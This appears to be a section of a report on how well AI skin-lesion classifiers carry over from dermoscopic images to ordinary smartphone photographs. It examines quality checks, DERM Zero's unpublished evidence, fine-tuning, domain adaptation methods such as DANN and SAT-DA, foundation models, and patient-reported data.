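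Some companies avoid unfamiliar lenses by accepting images only from certain dermatoscopes. *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device* describes an American phone system, Sklip, that takes images only from its own dermatoscopes and three Heine models. This limits the acquisition shift, but a clinic with any other lens has to buy a supported one.

### Quality checks and the pictures they reject

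A quality check is a program that grades a picture before the classifier receives it. The DermAI app, described by Bezerra and colleagues, asks users to hold the phone about 5 centimetres from the skin and centre the lesion with on-screen guides. It shows the square it will cut from the frame, so users can see whether the lesion fills enough of it. A small network on the phone then checks the picture's quality, giving it yes-or-no ratings for sharpness, blur, exposure and compression damage. If the picture fails, the app asks for another while the patient is still there.

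The main benefit of a quality check is that it requests a new photograph immediately, so nobody has to contact the patient again. The check cannot improve a picture, though, and a stricter check rejects more usable ones. It also cannot detect a lack of diagnostic evidence, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a mole can pass every test and still show nothing below the skin's surface.

DERM+'s image check rejected 82 of the 1,074 lesions, or 7.6 percent, and the published accuracy percentages cover only the rest. HealthDay does not give the diagnoses of those 82. If they had the same mix as the others, about 10 were melanomas and 40 were harmless. The table shows how DERM+'s results would change with three ways of counting them.

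| Treatment of the 82 rejected lesions | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 118 of 126 (93.7%) | 117 of 479 (24.4%) |
| Counted as errors | 118 of 136 (86.8%) | 117 of 519 (22.5%) |
| Sent to a doctor | 128 of 136 (94.1%) | 117 of 519 (22.5%) |

In a hospital, the last row is realistic, because a doctor can examine anyone whose picture fails. At home, a person who gets no answer may give up, and the result would be closer to the middle row. The effect would be larger if melanomas were harder to photograph than other lesions, for instance because they are too big for the lens.

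Physics World reports that reviewers of consumer apps want studies to include failures caused by poor image quality. Training data has the same gap, since Alves and colleagues note that low-quality images have usually been removed from public dermoscopic databases before release.

### DERM Zero and the ordinary smartphone

Skin Analytics (2026) announced in a press release on 15 June 2026 that DERM Zero, a version of DERM for standard smartphones, had European certification and needed no dermatoscope. The user takes one photograph showing the lesion's location and one close-up. Within seconds, DERM Zero returns either a referral to a specialist or a result of no further action, without a clinician checking the decision. The company lists 33 compatible phones, covering the iPhone 11 to 17 and various Samsung Galaxy models, and plans to offer the service through healthcare providers.

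The certificate is a CE mark in Class III, the European Union's highest risk class for medical devices. Scarlet, a private body authorized to certify such devices, issued it. Scarlet has presumably seen evidence on phone photographs, but the release cites none. The release's accuracy claims, including that it finds 98 percent of cancers and performs at least as well as a dermatologist in person, are about DERM, which Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* describes as working with a dermatoscope in a clinic.

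No published study appears to report DERM Zero's accuracy on smartphone photographs taken without a dermatoscope lens. The claim that patients get the same decisions without the lens therefore comes only from the company, Skin Analytics, and measurements in this field give reason to doubt it. Its *Introducing DERM Zero* states that the system identifies "microscopic features invisible to the naked eye", which is plausible with a dermatoscope but doubtful without one.

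There is much more evidence for DERM itself. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives the company's monitoring results from December 2023 to November 2025.

| Cancer | Cases | Share that DERM flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All skin cancer | 9,742 | 98% |
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 97% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 98% |

The company also reports a negative predictive value of 99.9 percent for melanoma, meaning that 99.9 percent of cleared lesions were not melanomas. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 2 percent of lesions were melanomas, a program that cleared lesions at random would reach 98 percent.

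These sensitivities could be too high because some missed cancers may never have been found, as with the consumer app whose developers drew cancers from its own user database. A 2026 poster, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, reports similar sensitivities of 94.6 to 98.1 percent for its groups of cancers and precancers, but all its authors work for the company. Hospitals already use the dermoscopic version. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is live across 18 hospital trusts in that region.

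The company could probably test DERM Zero on images it already has, because Marsden and colleagues also photographed the lesions in their study without a dermoscopic lens. If the company did not train on those images, the test would show how much accuracy DERM Zero loses.

### Fine-tuning on labelled photographs

Changing the model is cheaper than buying new equipment. The simplest change, resetting the decision threshold, recovered only about a third of Moleanalyzer pro's lost sensitivity, so most work has gone into retraining.

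Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new images. A developer starts with the weights that the network learned from dermoscopic images and gives it photographs with known diagnoses. For each photograph, the loss is usually

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A melanoma that scores 0.2 for melanoma has a loss of 1.61, and one that scores 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. The developer shifts the weights to lower the loss, as in ordinary training, but in smaller steps, so that the network keeps most of what it learned before. Many developers also freeze the early layers, which detect simple edges and colours, and adjust only the later ones. A separate set of photographs shows when to stop, because a network with millions of weights can soon memorise a few hundred pictures.

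Bezerra and colleagues show how labelled photographs from the place where a classifier is used can affect its accuracy. They trained several network designs on phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, from the hospital that used their app, or from both. The table gives the average accuracy across six diagnoses.

| Training images | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on the app's hospital | Tested on Diverse Dermatology Images |
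|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| The app's hospital | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |
| Both, after a quality filter on PAD-UFES-20 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 57.0% |
| Both, plus Diverse Dermatology Images | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.8% |

Training on local photographs raised accuracy at the hospital from 49.8 to 80.4 percent, but part of that gain may not be real. The images were apparently not split by patient, which could inflate accuracy even more here than on PAD-UFES-20 because the hospital's 3,401 images show only 200 lesions, about 17 pictures of each.

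The American collection gives a cleaner result. The networks trained on the hospital's photographs had seen none of its lesions, yet they were right 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for those trained on PAD-UFES-20. The gain is large, but the accuracy is still poor. Each network did best on the kind of photographs it was trained on. In Bezerra and colleagues' figures, adding the American images to the training set raised accuracy from 57.0 to 77.8 percent on that collection and lowered it by about 5 points on the other two, although they write that it did not improve performance.

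These results all concern a move from one set of photographs to another. They agree with the Stanford study, in which a random fifth of the new cases helped little but cases chosen for their rare conditions helped a lot. In both studies, developers needed labelled photographs from the clinic where they wanted to use the model.

### Training a network to hide the image type

Most clinics have many photographs without a confirmed diagnosis. Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained on one kind of image to work on another, and some methods need no labels for the new images. The best known of these is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which is designed to learn features that are equally useful for dermoscopic images and photographs.

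The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. A diagnosis classifier uses those features to predict melanoma or naevus, and it is trained only on the dermoscopic images because only they have diagnosis labels. An image-type classifier uses the features to predict whether each image is dermoscopic or a smartphone photograph. It needs no manual labelling, since the developer knows which images came from a dermatoscope.

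The training balances two losses:

E = L(diagnosis) − λ × L(type)

L(diagnosis) is the average loss of the diagnosis classifier, L(type) is the average loss of the image-type classifier, and λ is a number the developer chooses. Training adjusts the weights of the diagnosis classifier and the feature extractor to reduce E, and the weights of the image-type classifier to reduce L(type). Because L(type) has a minus sign in E, the feature extractor is trained to increase the same loss that the image-type classifier is trained to reduce.

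Suppose the image-type classifier gives the right type a probability of 0.9, so that L(type) is 0.11, and L(diagnosis) is 0.40. With λ at 0.5, E is 0.35. The extractor then changes its features so that the image-type classifier can only guess, giving each type a probability of 0.5, and L(type) rises to 0.69. Even if L(diagnosis) worsens to 0.45, E falls to 0.10, so training favors the change. With a larger λ, the extractor loses more diagnostic accuracy to hide the image type.

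In practice, a single step does both jobs. The computer works out how each feature should change to help the image-type classifier, then multiplies that correction by −λ before passing it to the extractor. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) proposed a similar technique to remove traces of the instrument that took a dermoscopic image.

### When hiding the image type fails

The method assumes that the two sets of images differ mainly in how people took them. If the diagnoses also differ, hiding the image type can cause errors. Suppose the extractor succeeds completely and the features of the two sets become indistinguishable. The diagnosis classifier must then call the same share of each set melanoma, whatever the true shares are. This gives a lower limit on its errors:

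error on dermoscopic images + error on photographs ≥ |difference in the share of melanomas|

The share of melanomas can differ greatly between public collections. In *Selective Alignment Transfer for Domain Adaptation in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2025), by Sultana, Lu and colleagues, melanomas make up 14.5 percent of one dermoscopic set, ISIC 2017, and 68.1 percent of a set of clinical photographs, Fitzpatrick17k. If a network removed all information about the image type from its features and made no mistakes on the dermoscopic images, it would call 14.5 percent of the photographs melanoma and be wrong on at least 53.6 percent of them. Real networks never remove this information completely, so they usually lose less accuracy.

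Matching features can fail even when both sets of images contain the same share of each diagnosis. Without labels for the photographs, the extractor could match the features of photographed naevi to those of dermoscopic melanomas, and the image-type classifier would be no better at telling the two image types apart. Because the extractor is trained to hide the image type, it may also discard useful evidence such as a visible pigment network, which helps to diagnose melanoma but is also a strong sign that an image came from a dermatoscope.

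### Results from dermoscopy to photographs

Sultana and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods, each starting from dermoscopic images of melanomas and naevi. Three use photographs without labels: DANN, described above; ADDA, which is also adversarial; and Deep CORAL, which instead makes the features vary together in the same way in both sets of images. The other four also use the photographs' diagnoses. One of them, the group's own SAT-DA, multiplies each of 1,408 features by a learned weight between 0 and 1. The weights are meant to favour features that behave alike in both kinds of image. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, on photographs held back from training.

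| Method | Labels for photographs | Derm7pt close-ups | Fitzpatrick17k photographs | PAD-UFES-20 phone photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic images only | No | 68.3 | not given | not given |
| DANN | No | 72.7 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| ADDA | No | 66.2 | 46.7 | 70.6 |
| Deep CORAL | No | 67.1 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| MCC | Yes | 51.7 | 62.2 | 47.6 |
| LIC | Yes | 72.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| ATDOC | Yes | 76.0 | 71.5 | 68.9 |
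| SAT-DA | Yes | 82.5 | 72.6 | 76.7 |

On the Derm7pt close-ups, DANN scored about 4 points higher than the network trained only on dermoscopic images, while ADDA, Deep CORAL and MCC did worse than that network. ADDA fell below chance on Fitzpatrick17k, where the share of melanomas differed most from the training images. That difference explains at most part of ADDA's result, because DANN did not fall below chance on the same images.

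The phone column is based on only about 10 melanomas, a fifth of those in PAD-UFES-20. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 72 on such a test could be off by about 19 points either way. The paper's margins are all below 1 point, but they probably reflect differences between training runs and leave out the effect of which lesions ended up in the test.

The baselines are also uncertain. Ordinary retraining on labelled images of both kinds gave an AUROC of 73.5 on the close-ups in one part of the paper and 55.6 elsewhere, in what appears to be the same set-up. SAT-DA's advantage over ordinary retraining is therefore either 9 or 27 points. The paper does not mention keeping Derm7pt's paired images together when the data were divided, so the training data may have included images of some test lesions.

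The version of SAT-DA that reached 82.5 on close-ups scored 65.2 on the phone photographs, which it had not trained on. Different patients may explain some of that drop, but adapting the model to one collection of close-ups did not prepare it for phone photographs from another collection.

In *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion*, Sultana, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled IMPS, a varied collection of clinical photographs, to test how well networks generalise after adaptation. They found that methods that used no labels for the photographs, particularly DANN, generalised better than supervised ones. A plausible reason is that supervised adaptation fits the network closely to the labelled photographs of one collection, which helps less on other collections.

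The two papers share their main authors but seem to disagree, since SAT-DA uses labels and did best in most of the later comparisons. Without SAT-DA, the later results are nearly tied. Averaged over all three experiments and every test set, including the dermoscopic ones, AUROC was about 70 for DANN, 68 for ATDOC and 71 for LIC, and less than 60 for MCC. Whether labels help seems to depend more on the method than on the labels. IMPS also draws on existing datasets, so a good result on it does not show that a network works in a new clinic.

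Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a more modest aim in an earlier paper, *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024). They combined several large outside datasets to help a clinic that has only a few labelled images of its own. Most hospitals are closer to that position than to having all of their images labelled or none.

### Foundation models

PanDerm learned from both photographs and dermoscopic images from the start. Its first round of training needs no diagnoses. The network learns to predict features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, so it has to learn what skin, moles and hair usually look like in each kind of image. A developer can then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. This suits phone photographs because they are much easier to get than biopsy results.

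There is little evidence that better capture or retraining recovers the accuracy lost on photographs. In the test by Anriot and colleagues, PanDerm did best with dermoscopic images alone, so the result is of little use for judging its accuracy on photographs. That version did about as well as mid-career physicians, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

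Sultana, Yap and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiDA-M*, use MONET, a foundation model that estimates the probability that an image shows a medical concept such as ulceration. They first train a teacher network on images and these probabilities. They then train a student network to reproduce the teacher's features and predictions from the image alone, so a patient would need to supply only a photograph.

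The probabilities can be wrong, so the teacher gives uncertain ones less weight. If MONET's probability for a concept is s, the weight is s² + (1 − s)², which is 0.5 when s is 0.5 and 0.91 when s is 0.95. The teacher then uses the weighted concepts to strengthen or weaken each image feature.

Sultana and colleagues argue that matching the two sets of features is not enough, because it ignores medical concepts that are the same in both kinds of image. This is reasonable for ulceration, which breaks the skin's surface, but doubtful for their other example, the pigment network, which glare usually hides in a photograph. They report that the student beat earlier methods on six datasets it had not trained on, with a marked gain in the share of melanomas it found.

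### Adding what the patient knows

Patients can report things a photograph can't show, such as whether a mole has grown or bled. Zhuo and colleagues built GAMF-Net to combine the phone photographs in PAD-UFES-20 with ten such facts, in three groups: age, history of cancer, and the lesion's site and behaviour. They left out whether a doctor had taken a biopsy, which would have revealed much about the diagnosis.

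The image network gives each of the six diagnoses a raw score. The program then uses each group of facts to calculate a correction for each diagnosis, and adds the average correction to the raw score. Suppose a photograph scores 1.0 for melanoma and 1.5 for naevus. If the three corrections for melanoma are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, their average is 0.6 and the melanoma score rises to 1.6. If the corrections for naevus average −0.3, its score falls to 1.2, so melanoma now has the higher score. When a patient answers no questions, the program uses the image scores alone.

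| Input | Balanced accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 61.5% | 88.7% |
| Photograph and facts, simply joined together | 61.7% | 87.8% |
| MetaBlock, an earlier method | 67.5% | 92.4% |
| GAMF-Net | 70.1% | 93.4% |

Simply joining the facts to the image features gave no real benefit, so the way of combining them matters. Facts about the lesion's site and behaviour helped most, with a balanced accuracy of 66.3 percent when they were the only group of facts used. A patient could answer most of the ten questions at home, which makes this remedy more practical for phones than any extra lens.

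The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Each test used new patients, but they all came from the same Brazilian programme. GAMF-Net also learns which answers are missing. If staff ask fewer questions about moles that look harmless, a blank field suggests a harmless mole. That clue would disappear at another clinic or in an app that requires every answer.

### New patients or held-out images

Developers have tested some remedies much more rigorously than others. A test on patients recruited for the study is more convincing than a test on part of an existing dataset.

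| Remedy | Tested on | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| DERM+ | New patients at several centres | Dermoscopic, by phone |
| Algorithms in the Menzies trial | New patients at two hospitals | Dermoscopic, by phone |
| DERM Zero | No published test | Phone photograph |
| Retraining on local photographs | Held-out images from the same hospital, and two public sets | Photographs |
| DANN, SAT-DA and similar methods | Held-out parts of public sets, and other public sets | Photographs and dermoscopic images |
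| GAMF-Net | Held-out patients in PAD-UFES-20 | Phone photographs |

All the tests on newly recruited patients used a lens. Published results for remedies for photographs taken without one come only from existing image collections, though some of these came from hospitals whose images were not used to train the network.

Even the trials with new patients only partly tested the algorithms under unfamiliar conditions. One of the hospitals in the Menzies trial is in Vienna, where the university clinic supplied part of HAM10000, the dataset used for ISIC's 2018 contest. The winning algorithm may therefore have been tested on patients much like those it was trained on, and it still scored 12 points below the specialists.

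Repeated testing on the same public sets can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose 20 teams each test a new method on the 10 or so melanomas in a held-out fifth of PAD-UFES-20, and none of the methods is any better than the rest. One team will still get the best score by luck, and its method is the most likely to attract attention. A larger set of phone photographs with hidden diagnoses, like the benchmark that accompanies MILK10k, would make such lucky results much rarer.
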